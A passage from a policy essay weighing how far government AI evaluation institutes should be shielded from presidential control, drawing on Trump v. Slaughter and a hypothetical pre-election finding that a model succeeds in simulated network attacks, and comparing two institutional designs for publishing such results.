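Finally, most people cannot check the risks of AI themselves. Someone who doubted the CDC in 2020 could at least ask a nurse how full the local hospital was, but most people have no similar way to check whether a model can break into a company's network until someone uses it to do so. They will therefore depend more on what trusted politicians tell them, so opinion could split quickly if party leaders took sides. Leaders have not done so yet, and obscurity protects the institutes, but they would not stay obscure for long after a serious accident.

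Taken together, these differences make the pandemic a better warning about political control than about partisan attack.

### The case against insulation

Insulating experts from politicians makes the experts less accountable to voters, a drawback that people who complain about politicization often understate. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the power of dismissal keeps officials "accountable to the President, and the President to the people", as Texas Standard reports. Voters can remove a president for keeping an official they dislike, but they have no remedy if nobody they elect can dismiss that official.

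Whether an AI model is "too dangerous" depends on how someone weighs a small chance of a terrible attack against useful medical research, or against the advantage a rival country might gain. Expertise in hacking does not qualify evaluators to make that judgment for everyone else. If evaluators also share a particular view of AI risk with the donors or companies that employed them, protecting them from dismissal would protect that view from challenge. Sweden's experience in 2020 shows that elected leaders can defer to a capable agency to avoid decisions they should make themselves.

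The dissenters in *Slaughter* pointed out that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. Congress is elected too, so a protected agency can be a democratic choice. But Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, warned that Congress may have granted agencies broad powers because it expected them to be independent, and that the president, who now controls those agencies, would probably veto any attempt to take the powers back. If Congress gives an AI institute the power to block releases, it should assume that a president it distrusts will one day direct the institute.

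Accountability to voters is a strong reason to let elected officials make decisions, but a much weaker reason to let them control findings. A president who allows a risky AI release can defend that choice at an election, but only if voters know what the tests found. If he can also hide the results, he can use that power to avoid being held accountable.

### A finding three weeks before an election

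Suppose an American institute finishes testing a popular company's next model 21 days before a presidential election. With its safeguards removed, the model completes a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. No earlier model succeeded more than once. The company plans to release the new model in two weeks. The president, who is running again, has praised the company, and his opponent says he has ignored the dangers of AI.

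The table describes two ways to set up the institute. The first resembles the present US center. The second applies most of the lessons above but lets the president dismiss the institute's head, which American law may require.

| | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal of the head | At any time | At any time |
| Publication | When officials approve | A short statement 10 days after testing, on a date fixed beforehand |
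| Who may delay it | Anyone senior enough to ask | The commerce secretary, with written reasons to a committee of both parties |
| Other evaluators | None with access | A foreign institute runs the same test |
| Decision on release | No clear owner | The commerce secretary, under a statute |

Under the first design, the head tells the White House, and an aide suggests more tests before anyone alarms the public. The request is reasonable, since 10 attempts is a small number, but it also suits the president, and the head cannot tell which reason matters more. No deadline requires her to publish, so she waits. If the result leaks five days before the vote, the opponent will call it a cover-up and the president will accuse disloyal staff of trying to sway the election. Voters will probably believe whichever candidate they already support. Publishing the result on her own authority would be no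 safer, because she would seem to have chosen the timing.

Under the second design, the company and the foreign institute learn of the result at once, and the company starts on repairs. Ten days later, the institute publishes a one-page statement reporting that the model succeeded in six of 10 attempts, that the true rate could plausibly be from about 26 to 88 percent, and that the test did not cover the safeguards customers will encounter. The statement leaves out the method and gives no advice on release. The commerce secretary then has four days to allow or stop the release and must defend the choice in public.

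The president may still call the statement a political attack, as Trump did with the FDA's vaccine standard in 2020, and the statement could affect the vote. But the institute set the publication date before anyone knew the result, and would have published good news on the same day. If the president dismisses the institute's head in the first week, the dismissal will be public, and the foreign institute can still publish its own result.

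The second design can also go wrong. The foreign institute might get only one success in 10. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about six times in a hundred, so the difference might mean nothing, but each campaign would quote the number it preferred. Or the secretary might cite security and delay the statement until after the election. The committee would know about the delay, but its members might be unable to discuss the reasons.

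A simpler rule would forbid the institute to publish anything in the month before an election, much as Britain restricts government announcements during campaigns. That would be fair to both candidates and keep the institute out of the news, but voters wouldn't learn of a danger that one candidate already knew about, even though the model would go on sale a week before they voted.
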